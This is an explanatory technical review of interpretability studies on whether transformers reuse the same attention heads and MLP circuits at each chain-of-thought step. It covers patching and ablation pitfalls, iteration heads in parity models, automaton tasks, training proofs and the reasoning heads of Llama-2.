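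The results also differ greatly between questions, which the averages don't show. In one subtraction problem, patching the heads with the best divergence scores cut the probability of the answer token from 23.9% to 2.5%, while patching those with the best margin scores raised it to 56.4%.

The researchers chose the heads separately for each question, using the same measure they then reported, which probably makes the results look better than they are. The random vectors went through their own selection, so the comparison with them is fairer. But the study did not fix one set of heads and test it on new questions. Some heads were still chosen for many questions. For example, when the researchers selected by divergence, one head in layer 14 was in the set for 21 of the 32 questions.

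### What broke when the heads were removed

To test whether the chosen heads were necessary, Dura and colleagues set them to zero. When the model reasoned in writing, they kept the heads at zero throughout. They also ran the test on direct answers and on bare equations such as "28.0 − 15.0 =". The table gives accuracy for heads chosen by divergence.

| Heads set to zero | Written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
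|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.63% | 31.25% | 34.38% |
| Chosen with same-question patches | 0% | 12.50% | 9.38% |
| Chosen with different-question patches | 9.38% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Chosen with random vectors | 12.50% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Drawn at random | 37.50% | 15.63% | 34.38% |

Removing randomly chosen heads did far less damage to written reasoning, so the choice of heads matters. But removing heads chosen by their response to random vectors did almost as much damage as removing the targeted heads (12.5% is four problems out of 32). Dura and colleagues suggest that ranking heads this way picks out those that are sensitive to any disturbance. The same may be true of some of the targeted heads.

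The errors varied. In a problem about floor tiles, the model kept repeating a multiplication and never reached "The answer is". In a problem about nails and planks, it started dividing 24 planks among six friends, because the worked example had been about sharing 24 cookies. In a problem about a Ferris wheel, it wrote that 18 − 10 is 5. With bare equations, it copied a number from the question, answering 28 for 28 − 15, or kept writing digits.

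Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning, not as a circuit used only for reasoning. The heads help the model finish its answer, keep the example separate from the question, and produce numbers. Losing any of these abilities could reduce accuracy to zero even if the model could still do the calculation at each step.

### Why a single answer position cannot show repetition

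Sequential activation patching covers the whole chain of thought, but it places every output it tests at the position that predicts the answer. This discards the timing of the steps, so the method can't show whether a head acts at the matching point of each step.

The method could even reject a head that does the same thing at every step. Suppose the model writes "6 + 2 = 8, 8 × 5 = 40", and one head fetches the next number to use, which is 2 in the addition and 5 in the multiplication. When those outputs are moved to the answer position, they favour 2 or 5. The answer begins with a 4, so the head scores badly, whereas a head that only copies the 40 at the end would score well.

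Dura and colleagues also combine their results in a way that removes evidence of repetition. They group results by part of speech, which averages the results for numbers in the addition with those for numbers in the multiplication. They keep each head only once, so a head among the best for both verbs and numbers counts for only one of them. Their ablation experiment removes the heads throughout the reasoning, so accuracy would be zero whether the heads mattered at every step or just one. A problem with a single operation has no second calculation in which to look for the same circuit.

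In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran a similar experiment with whole residual vectors, which carry much more than the output of a single head. Using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they copied the vector of one reasoning token into the last position of a prompt that asked for a direct answer, then let the model continue writing.

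Llama answered 8.7% of the problems correctly when asked directly, but for 99.5% of all the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer. A problem counts toward the 99.5% if patching any token, in any of about half the layers, works even once. When the researchers replaced the vectors behind the successful patches with random ones of equal length, 20.7% of those patches still worked. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same kind of patch but labels each vector as recovering the correct answer or failing to, so a single success doesn't count as success for the whole trace.

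The success rate for individual patches is more informative. In Llama, vectors from the first quarter of the reasoning led to the correct answer 33.6% of the time, and those from the last quarter only 22.0%. If the vectors simply accumulated results step by step, the later ones should do better. Mehrafarin and colleagues also found that vectors from verbs and names more often made the model write out its reasoning, while those from numbers and operators tended to produce short answers that were rarely correct. A patch may therefore succeed by getting the model to reason in writing, in which case the steps happen after the patch.

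### When other components make up for the loss

Removing a component can mislead a researcher even when it is the right component at the right step, because another component may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which named this effect, reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, the effect of another layer increased.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation for a single head. They start from its direct effect, the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit. If nothing compensates, removing the head lowers the logit by that amount, so they define

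$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

For example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

In Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of heads with outputs from unrelated text and measured the effect over a million tokens. Other components partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but how much they compensated varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's own contribution, so the prediction improved without the head.

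This variation is a particular problem when comparing steps. A head could contribute equally at steps 2, 3 and 4, but if other components compensate at steps 2 and 4, removing it will hurt performance only at step 3. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that different components handle different steps. Recording the head's direct effect at each step helps to catch this error, as does removing the suspected substitutes together with the head. Compensation is usually incomplete, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, who say that substitutes restored about 70% of the lost effect in the hydra experiments and that the rest is often still visible.

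Some of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from rescaling rather than from another component substituting for the removed head. The model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling magnifies everything that is left, including other support for the correct token.

### Activations the model would never produce

The magnification from rescaling depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The magnification occurred on 100% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from unrelated text. Zero ablation can therefore measure something besides the loss of the head, even when no later component compensates for that loss.

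Patching carries a similar risk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common kinds of intervention and found that each pushed activations further from their natural range than ordinary variation would, even when the model's behaviour looked right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a case where a patch worked by activating a normally dormant parallel pathway. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

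Dura and colleagues put outputs from about a dozen heads, computed at different words of the reasoning, into one position. The model would almost never produce that combination by itself. Their comparison with random vectors rules out the possibility that any disturbance helps, but real outputs in an unnatural combination could still help through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

### The choice of corruption and measure

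The choice of corrupted input can change which components appear to matter. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" in two ways, by adding random noise to the vectors for the name and by replacing the name with "The Colosseum". When they searched GPT-2 XL for the layers that recall such facts, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. In another task, where the model had to work out which of two people received something, noise made one helpful head appear harmful. They recommend replacement because the model still receives the kind of text it normally handles.

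When a model reasons, it is harder to make two runs differ in only one way. Dura and colleagues compared a run with reasoning to one without it, but the worked examples in the two prompts also had different questions and numbers. The patched outputs may therefore carry information about the examples as well as the reasoning.

The result of a patching test also depends on how the effect is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a token's logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which makes small contributions easier to see. But this difference also rises if a patch only lowers the wrong answer's score, so they advise checking each token's score separately.

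### What a step-specific ablation needs

Removing a head at step 3 can affect later steps in two ways. It can leave a wrong state in the text, and it can alter the key and value vectors that later tokens read from the positions where the model worked on step 3. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* blocks attention to one earlier piece of reasoning but ignores how this would change the keys and values of the pieces in between. This approximation is reasonable for estimating influence, but it cannot separate the internal effect from the effect of the written text.

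The final answer is also a poor measure of damage to one step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes interventions on one written step at a time, including deleting it. The model could often still recover the answer from other steps because the reasoning repeated the same information.

It is possible to intervene on attention heads at a chosen point in the reasoning. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) paused a model after a reasoning step and changed the outputs of the 7% of heads whose activity best predicted the type of step. The number of steps that departed from a straight line of reasoning rose or fell with the strength of the change. Making the same change to the 7% of heads that predicted worst had little effect. This experiment tests whether the heads influence the course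 of the reasoning, but not whether they carry out the work of a given step.

A test of the work itself would have to go further:

1. Choose the heads on one set of problems and test them on another.
2. Give the model correct written text up to step $k$.
3. Change the head's output only where the model works on step $k$, using its output at the same step of a problem that differs only in what that step needs.
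4. Measure the result of step $k$ immediately, before the model writes anything else.
5. Put the correct result into the text, let the head work normally again, and measure step $k+1$.
6. Do the same at every step, and repeat the whole test with equally many other heads.

$D_{k,j}$ is the loss of accuracy at step $j$ when the researcher changes an attention head's output at step $k$. If the head does the same job at every step, $D_{k,k}$ should be large for every $k$. If $D_{k,k+1}$ is also large, even though the text now contains the correct result for step $k$, step $k+1$ must depend on the altered internal vectors as well as on what the model wrote.

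Matching problems are easy to build for parity but rarely possible for free-form reasoning. Changing one number in a word problem can change the wording, length and even order of the solution, so there may be no matching step to take the replacement output from.

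## Do small models trained on step-by-step tasks reuse one circuit at every step?

In several cases, small models do reuse one circuit at every step. The clearest example is a two-layer transformer that solves parity by writing out each state. It uses the same attention heads and MLPs for the same purpose at every step, and only the information passing through them changes. A larger model trained on a harder task also relies on the same layers at each step, but it is less clear whether it reuses the same units within those layers.

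### The iteration head

Cabannes and colleagues trained models on three iterative tasks, each with its own rule $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ for updating the state. One is parity. Another is copying, where the new state is the input item. In the third, the model multiplies the old state by the input item, adds 1, and takes the remainder after division by 11.

Each training sequence lists the inputs, then an end-of-input mark, then the states in order. In a parity example, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 are at positions 1 to 4, the end mark is at position 5, and the states 1, 1, 0, 1 are at positions 6 to 9.

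Suppose the model has written state 2 at position 7 and now has to predict state 3. The circuit works as follows:

1. The attention head in layer 1 attends to the end mark and copies its position, 5.
2. The MLP in layer 1 works out which input is due: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The attention head in layer 2 attends to position 3 and copies the input there, which is 1.
4. The MLP in layer 2 combines this input with the previous state, also 1, and returns 0.

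The same four operations produce every state. At step 1, the end mark stands in for the initial state, 0.

| Step | Model predicts from | Input due | Input fetched | Previous state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 5 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Position 6 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Position 7 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Position 8 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

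An iteration head, despite its name, is a circuit that spans two layers and contains two attention heads. The second head attends to the input item. No head has to retrieve the previous state, because the model predicts each new state from the position of the last one, where that state is already in the residual stream.

### What the trained models learned

Cabannes and colleagues first worked out this circuit on paper, then trained transformers to see whether they would learn it. Their standard model had two layers, with one attention head each, and used 128-dimensional vectors. They trained it on random inputs of every length from 1 to 32, with 1,024 sequences per length, and tested it on an equal number of new sequences.

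The attention maps matched the design. With 29 inputs, the first head attended to the end mark at position 30 whenever the model was writing states, and the second head's attention moved one input to the right at each step. For a given input length, changing the inputs barely changed the maps, so position alone determines where each head attends. The token the second head copies still depends on the problem, because different problems can have different tokens at the same position.

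The second head is therefore used again at the same point in each step and carries that step's content. The first head supplies the same position every time, so it would fail the content test on its own, but the circuit as a whole passes.

To check that the model needed these heads, the researchers edited the attention weights. Accuracy stayed perfect when they forced each head to attend only to the expected token. It fell almost to chance when they blocked either the first head's attention to the end mark or the second head's attention to the input due at that step. Each layer had only one head, so no other head in the same layer could take over. These are overall accuracies, so they don't measure how much each step was affected.

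The researchers also separated the part of the model that fetches inputs from the part that applies the rule. They trained a model on copying, then retrained only its second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy on parity in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Both attention heads were unchanged from the copying task, so the same circuit fetched the inputs for both tasks. Copying doesn't require the previous state, but the state was in the residual stream anyway, where the retrained MLP could use it.

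Cabannes and colleagues found a less clean separation in more general settings, where the rule was spread over the second MLP, the matrices that determine what the second head writes, and the model's final output matrix.

The order of training also mattered. In an experiment with inputs of up to 16 items, models took about 1,000 epochs to learn parity from scratch, but fewer than 300 in total if they spent the first 200 on the multiply-and-add task. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that parity is slow to learn because it has many possible solutions, which pull the weights in different directions during training. The result of the multiply-and-add task depends on the order of the inputs, which rules out many alternative solutions. Once a model had formed an iteration head on that task, it could reuse the head for parity.

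### When training finds a different circuit

A model can write a correct chain of states without an iteration head. Cabannes and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer could learn to write correct parity chains, although an iteration head needs two layers. When all the training inputs were very short, models may also have learned different circuits for different input lengths.

Models with small vectors sometimes learned a variant in which the first head copied each item to the next position while reading the input, so every even position held two items. The second head then attended only to even positions. With four inputs, it would attend to position 4 at both steps 3 and 4, and the model would use a different stored item each time. Someone reading only the attention map could easily conclude that the head fetched input 4 twice.

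In a model with three layers and two heads per layer, the researchers found a similar circuit, but it was spread across several heads and layers. Removing one head might therefore have little effect on performance even if the circuit is essential, so the clear result from the smallest model may be hard to reproduce in larger ones.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to infer the circuit from the text. It proves that two transformers can write the same chains for the same problems and always answer correctly, yet use the chains differently. One still answers correctly when the steps are shuffled, because it takes its answer from the most frequent symbol. The other checks each token against the one before it, so it accepts a shuffled chain only if the shuffle leaves the sequence unchanged.

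### A harder task with sixty states

Parity has only two states, and a model can solve it without following the order of the inputs. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied a task with fewer shortcuts. Each input is an element of the group $A_5$, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The state is the result of applying all the inputs so far, in order.

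The task has the same form as parity, $q_i = F(q_{i-1}, m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the input and $q_i$ is the state. A finite state automaton works this way, with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the design and size of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) to write one state per token.

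Zhang and colleagues then used activation patching at each step, with pairs of prompts that led to different next states. The components that mattered were the first MLP, at the position of input $m_i$, and MLPs in the last few layers, at the position from which the model predicts the next state. They reported that this circuit hardly changed from step to step and that attention heads had little impact.

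In a logit lens analysis averaged over all steps, the last MLP accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's logit. The first MLP made the identity of the input item easier to read in the residual stream. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a smaller model, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. Attention fetches the values of variables, and an MLP adds them.

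#### Neurons that stand for states

Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each neuron in the late MLPs helped produce one particular state. Of the 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of previous state and input, exactly 60 lead to any given next state. For each neuron, they picked the 60 combinations in which it contributed most to the resulting state. They assigned the neuron to a state if these overlapped enough with the 60 combinations that lead to that state.

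They used this method to assign to states 90.0% of the neurons in the last MLP, 79.6% in the one before it, and 38.7% in the one before that. The threshold was an F1 score of 0.2, which here means 12 of the 60 combinations matched, while a random choice of 60 would match one on average. Only about 15.5% of the last MLP's neurons matched a state perfectly.

The comparison with a random choice probably makes the method look better than it is. Each combination's score is the neuron's activity multiplied by how strongly its fixed vector favours the resulting state. A neuron that fired at random but whose vector strongly favoured one state would tend to score highest on the combinations leading to that state. The 90.0% therefore reflects which states the neurons' vectors favour as well as when the neurons fire.

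A second test compared the sets of neurons active on different prompts. The sets should overlap if two prompts lead to the same state, but not otherwise. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap as the number of neurons active on both prompts divided by the number active on either. At every step, it was close to 1 for prompts with the same next state and close to 0 for prompts with different ones. They found the same kind of structure in a model several times larger and in tasks based on two other groups of 60 elements.

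The evidence for repetition is weaker for individual neurons than for whole MLPs. Among the most active neurons in the last MLP, 79.7% belonged to the group assigned to the correct state, but only 25.3% of that group was among the most active. Zhang and colleagues take the 25.3% figure to mean that different steps activate different neurons. But the same quarter of the group might be active every time, or the cut-off for "most active" might have excluded neurons that were also contributing. Comparing the neurons active for the same state at steps 3 and 7 would separate these possibilities.

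### Why did the attention heads seem unimportant?

Cabannes and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy almost to chance by blocking one head's attention, while Zhang and colleagues found that heads hardly mattered. Other experiments in the second study show that its model's heads do carry the input item, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

At every step, some heads moved information from the position of $m_i$ to the position of the last state, much like the second head in the iteration circuit. A probe on the middle and later layers could read $m_i$ at the last state's position with an average accuracy above 0.9. When the researchers blocked attention from that position to the position of $m_i$, the accuracy fell almost to zero.

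The patching results also imply that the heads matter. Patching the first MLP at the position of $m_i$ changes the state predicted at a different position. Only attention can move information between positions, so some heads must carry the change across.

Zhang and colleagues do not resolve the difference. Judging from the two designs, the most likely explanation is that they patched one head at a time in a model with 12 heads per layer. If several heads bring over the same item, the others still supply the original value when one is replaced. Blocking attention to the position cuts off all of them at once. The models that Cabannes and colleagues used had only one head per layer, so blocking it removed the whole route.

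The way Zhang and colleagues measured the effect may have made the heads look weaker still. With $q$ as the original next state, $q'$ as the other prompt's next state, and $P$ and $P^*$ as the probabilities before and after the patch, the measure is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac12\left[\frac{P^*(q')-P(q')}{P(q')}+\frac{P(q)-P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right].$$

The first term can become very large because it divides by a probability that starts near zero. Suppose $q$ starts at 0.90 and $q'$ at 0.001. If patching a late MLP changes them to 0.05 and 0.90, the patch scores about 458. If patching a head changes them to 0.80 and 0.05, the patch scores about 25. The head patch makes the other state fifty times more likely, but its score would look faint on a chart scaled to the MLP's.

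Patching also tends to rate late components, such as the last few MLPs, as more important than the heads that feed them. The two studies therefore both fit an account in which attention heads fetch the input and an MLP applies the rule.

### Skipped steps, wrong states and longer inputs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their model depended on the states it had written. They trained it on sequences containing only some of the 60 rearrangements, then tested it on sequences that mixed all of them. It still solved the task perfectly, which would be unlikely if it had memorised patterns in the input.

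Wrong states put into the text did almost no harm if they came before the latest state, but a wrong latest state reduced accuracy at the next token to 0.017. This failure is consistent with a working circuit, because in this task applying the correct rule to a wrong state always gives a wrong result.

Training on text with such errors raised the accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896 but also changed the circuit. The retrained model appeared to recover the correct state from the hidden vector at the previous position, where it had computed that state. Blocking the last layer's attention to that position reduced the accuracy of a probe for the next state from above 0.9 to almost zero. The same block made little difference in the model trained on text without errors. The circuit a model reuses at each step therefore depends partly on whether its training text contained errors.

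Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences that left out some intermediate states at random, then probed the vector from which the model predicts the next token. They could read the next three states from it, and the later states became readable in later layers. When they suppressed the next state inside the model, the one after it became almost unreadable. They conclude that successive layers carried out successive updates. Such a model still repeats the operation, but it uses different components each time, even though it was trained on written steps.

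The model did badly on longer inputs. For this test, the researchers trained it on sequences of up to 20 inputs and removed the explicit position information, which had helped other models handle longer text.

| Number of inputs | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |

An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running state from token to token, scored 1 at every length. If the transformer had reused the same circuit at each step, an extra step should have been no harder than the others. The rule doesn't change at step 21, so the transformer may have trouble finding the right input among more of them, though this is a guess. Zhang and colleagues instead looked at the MLP neurons and found that, beyond the training length, the active neurons matched the correct state much less often. In some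 tests, the match improved again in the last few steps, so they doubt that choosing the right neurons is the main obstacle.

### What researchers have proved about training

These experiments show what particular models learned. A few proofs also show that training can produce a reusable circuit, but only for very simplified transformers.

#### Short problems can teach a circuit for long ones

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, analysed a one-layer transformer on problems made of named variables. For example, on a clock with six hours, a problem might start with $x_0 = 3$ and have the instructions "$x_1$ is $x_0$ plus 2" and "$x_2$ is $x_1$ plus 5". The model first writes $x_1 = 5$ and then $x_2 = 4$, and each of these written answers is one step.

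At each step, attention must find the next instruction and the latest answer, and the MLP must apply the instruction to that answer. Unlike the iteration head, attention here has to retrieve the latest answer because the simplified model has no residual stream to carry it.

In the proof, the model is first trained on one-step problems, which contain nothing irrelevant, so the MLP can learn the rule while attention remains uniform. It is then trained on two-step problems, and only the attention weights change. Huang and colleagues prove that this training is enough for the model to solve much longer clock-type problems almost perfectly. The problem length it can handle grows as $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

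The MLP works equally well at any length because it receives only what attention passes to it. Attention is more sensitive to length because each added clause takes a little weight from the two relevant ones. If each relevant clause gets 1,000 times the weight of an irrelevant one, the two together get 99.6% of the attention when there are eight irrelevant clauses and 86% when there are 318. If the ratio is only 50, their share falls from 93% to 24%. A model can therefore be accurate on short problems even if its circuit will fail on long ones.

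A model trained on five-step clock problems solved problems of up to 160 steps almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the instructions, it still attended to the one that mentioned the right variable. The inputs in the $A_5$ task have no names, so the model has to track their order to know which one comes next. This difference may help explain why the model in the $A_5$ study failed on problems just longer than those it was trained on.

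Problems involving all 120 permutations of five objects were harder. The proof guarantees good results only up to a constant multiple of the training length, and the trained model also generalised poorly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant instructions that happen to give the correct result. A model that attends to one of these still answers correctly, so training stops strengthening its attention to the right one.

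This can't fully explain their experimental results, because the odds are similar in the two tasks. A random permutation of five objects sends a given object to the right place one time in five, and a random instruction on a six-hour clock gives the right result one time in six. The proof also shows that in the permutation task, the MLP gives unequal weight to the instruction and the state, which makes it harder for attention to balance the two.

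Training the model on its own answers to longer problems fixed this. The researchers had it answer problems twice as long as those it had trained on, trained it on these answers, and repeated the process at 10, 20 and 40 steps. The final model was nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps.

#### Two heads and two phases

Some procedures need more than one kind of step. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that has to find the path from the root of a tree to a goal. A node may have several children but only one parent, so it is easier to start at the goal and work up. The model first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

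Suppose the root is node 1, its child is node 3, and the goal is node 7, a child of node 3. The tree has other branches too. The two heads divide the work as follows:

| Step | First head reads | First head writes | Second head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The edge from 3 to 7, in the tree | 7, 3 | Marker for "backward" |
| 2 | The edge from 1 to 3, in the tree | 3, 1 | Marker for "backward" |
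| 3 | The pair written at step 2 | 1, 3 | Marker for "forward" |
| 4 | The pair written at step 1 | 3, 7 | Marker for "forward" |

In both phases, the first head finds a pair that ends in the current node and writes it in reverse order. The second head controls the phase, and its marker changes when the path reaches the root. The first head can serve both phases because the marker also affects where it looks for pairs. It searches the tree in the backward phase and the model's own earlier text in the forward phase.

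Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, finds this solution when all the trainable weights start at zero. They also prove that the trained model works on new trees whose nodes come from the same set. In their experiments, the error on 1,024 varied test trees fell toward zero.

The heads specialised partly because of the design, although the researchers describe them as learning to specialise by themselves. Before training, the researchers restricted the first head to writing nodes and the second to writing phase markers. Training determined where each head attended and when the marker changed. The proof does not show that two unrestricted heads would divide the task in this way.

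#### Why written steps can make learning easier

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive upper limits on a model's error on new parity problems. The limit grows in proportion to the input length when the model writes out its steps, but exponentially when it answers directly, because each written step involves only two bits while a direct answer depends on all of them. The result assumes an idealised training process that favours small weights and solutions that still work after small changes to the weights.

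An upper limit on error does not prove that direct answers must fail. Cabannes and colleagues found that, among models with vectors of only 32 entries, those that answered directly did better at parity than those that wrote out the states, for inputs of up to 32 bits. Models this small had trouble identifying which input to process next, while adding up 32 bits was comparatively easy.

Training can also remove the written steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn to move the steps of a parity problem from written tokens into its layers. Each layer combines pairs of results from the layer below. In a trained four-layer model, attention in each layer concentrated on exactly those pairs. The model still repeated the same kind of computation, but with different components in each layer.

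### What these tasks leave out

Most of these tasks use one token per step, which makes some kinds of repetition almost inevitable. The model must produce each state in one forward pass, and every pass runs all the layers, so the last MLP could be important at every step even if the model handled each step differently. Stronger evidence comes from what the components carry, such as the second head's move to the next input or the groups of neurons that correspond to states.

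When a step spans many tokens, unlike in parity, it matters at which token a layer's activity is measured. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical transformer that imitates a computer one instruction at a time. For each instruction, it writes out the changed memory bit by bit, followed by a mark that ends the step. The layers that read the memory run at every token, but their results are reliable only at the end mark, because before then they may read a value that is only partly written. Averaging their activity over the whole step would mix the reliable result with many that are not.

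The rule $F$ also stays the same throughout, whereas a person solving a word problem may divide at one step, look up a fact at the next and then go back to fix a mistake. The path-finding task changes phase once, but at a fixed point in the procedure. None of these experiments requires the model to choose among many operations, so they can't show whether the model uses the same circuit each time it makes such a choice.

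The training data is also unusually helpful because it gives the correct state after every input. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) turns permutation problems into Python sessions that shuffle the values of variables and show those values only occasionally. Transformers learned the task only when the sessions showed the values often. A recurrent model, which carries an internal state from token to token, could learn it reliably, and a single head in its twelfth layer appeared to do the tracking. Ordinary text rarely reports the full state after every change, so a language model trained on it may be less likely to develop a circuit like the iteration head.

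## Do pretrained language models use the same heads from one written step to the next?

Pretrained language models probably reuse some attention heads from step to step, but the evidence is less direct than for small models trained on a single task. The earliest detailed study found that a few hundred heads could be used for every part of a written solution, which is too many to identify a stage. Later researchers found much smaller sets of heads for particular decisions, but they averaged over steps instead of comparing one step with the next. It is also unclear how much a pretrained model relies on the steps it writes, because it can still read the original question at every step.

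### Ten subtasks in one solution

Dutta and colleagues studied Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. They gave it six worked examples and then a puzzle in the same format. A correct solution to the puzzle about Max has five short sentences. The first two restate that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and the third concludes that Max is a tumpus. The fourth restates that tumpuses are bright, and the fifth concludes that Max is bright. For each sentence, the model first selects the subject, then copies a stated fact or infers a new one. Because the creatures are invented, the model can't answer from facts it learned in training.

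For each subtask, the researchers then removed as many heads as they could while trying to keep accuracy near 90% of the full model's. They removed a head by replacing its output with an average.

| Subtask | Kind | Next word | Heads kept | Accuracy relative to full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decide | Max | 549 | 1.00 |
| 1 | Copy | lempus | 470 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Decide | Lempuses | 407 | 0.96 |
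| 3 | Copy | tumpuses | 407 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Decide | Max | 470 | 0.99 |
| 5 | Infer | tumpus | 549 | 0.93 |
| 6 | Decide | Tumpuses | 549 | 0.94 |
| 7 | Copy | bright | 407 | 0.88 |
| 8 | Decide | Max | 407 | 0.95 |
| 9 | Infer | bright | 361 | 0.91 |

These accuracies cover only the cases that the full model got right. That model wrote a fully correct solution for only 35.9% of the puzzles.

Subtasks of the same kind sometimes needed different numbers of heads. The first inference needed 549 and the second 361. Dutta and colleagues point out that the answer to the second inference, "bright", already appears in the question as the claim to check, whereas nothing in the question suggests the answer to the first, that Max is a tumpus. The first decision was also sensitive to the removal of heads, probably because the model has little to indicate which fact should come first.

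### One mechanism, or too many heads?

Dutta and colleagues scored heads separately for deciding, copying and inferring. The heads they chose for inferring were the smallest set that worked well on all ten subtasks. The researchers attribute this to the operations that inferring requires. To get from "Max is a lempus" and "Lempuses are tumpuses" to "Max is a tumpus", the model has to link the three names, find the matching pattern in the earlier text, and copy the right word. Deciding and copying need only some of these operations, so the heads chosen for inferring can perform those tasks too.

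On this reading, the model applies one general mechanism at every step. This mechanism resembles an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The researchers also tried keeping only the heads for one kind of subtask, and took the results as further evidence that the model does not handle the three kinds separately.

The other interpretation is that the set is too large to reveal much about reasoning. Two random sets of 407 heads out of 1,024 would share about 162 heads. Many of the 407 heads may do work required for any text, such as joining the pieces of an invented name or placing a word correctly in a sentence. The researchers do not report a comparison with random sets of the same size, which would show how much accuracy depends on these particular heads.

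Some of the overlap also comes from the method. The researchers appear to have used one ranking of heads for all ten subtasks, since the same range of scores always removed the same number of heads. If so, the 361 heads kept for subtask 9 also belong to the set for every other subtask. The experiment shows that one large set of heads is enough for all ten subtasks, but not that a separate search for each subtask would find the same set.

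The name "inference heads" is imprecise. To score a head, the researchers switched off all heads at one token of an inference, restored that head alone, and measured how far the model's prediction moved back towards the original. They found that heads with unusually high or low scores mattered most, so they removed heads with scores near the average first. The remaining set therefore includes some heads that did the least to restore the original prediction.

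Given these problems, the large set is weak evidence for a repeated stage. The individual heads that write the answers are more informative.

### Heads that write the answer

Dutta and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output to find heads that directly favoured the correct next word. These answer-writing heads were all in layer 16 or later, with layer 16 being halfway through the model.

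Some of the strongest heads recurred across subtasks, and in the examples the researchers list, the subtasks that shared heads were of the same kind. Subtasks 1 and 3, both copying, shared top heads. So did subtasks 2, 4 and 8, which are decisions, and subtasks 5 and 9, the two inferences. A head shared by subtasks 1 and 3 would have to favour "lempus" in subtask 1 and "tumpuses" in subtask 3. One would expect these overlaps if a head did the same job on new content at matching points.

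These heads meet the tests for recurrence, timing and content better than the large set does. They do not pass the fourth test, because the researchers left all the answer-writing heads switched on so that they could see the parallel routes without other heads compensating for a missing one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the second inference would fail without the heads it shares with the first.

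Dutta and colleagues then traced how the answers reached these heads. For each answer-writing head, they found the token it attended to most and looked for earlier heads that had put the answer there. They repeated this until they reached the first layer or the first token.

In one copying example, seven heads wrote the answer, and eight heads had collected it, all from the question. In an example of the first inference, three heads wrote the answer. Four heads had collected it from the question and four from the solution written so far.

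Across all ten subtasks, the source changed as follows:

- For subtasks 0 to 3, 6 and 7, heads collected the answer from the question.
- For subtasks 4, 5, 8 and 9, some heads also collected it from the model's own text.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that the separate routes carry out different algorithms. Much of the change may have a simpler explanation, because a head that searched for the right word wherever it occurred would also change its source without changing its algorithm. At subtask 7, the model has not yet written "bright", so the word appears only in the question. By subtask 9, it also appears in the model's own output. Subtask 6 fits too, because "Tumpuses" with a capital letter probably begins with a different token from the "tumpus" that the model has just written.

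Some heads took the right word from the worked examples, where it belonged to a different puzzle. Most of these heads were before layer 16, and fewer appeared as the solution progressed. They happen to supply the right token here but would push the model towards a wrong one on a puzzle with different facts. A head can therefore favour the correct answer at a step without doing the reasoning the step requires.

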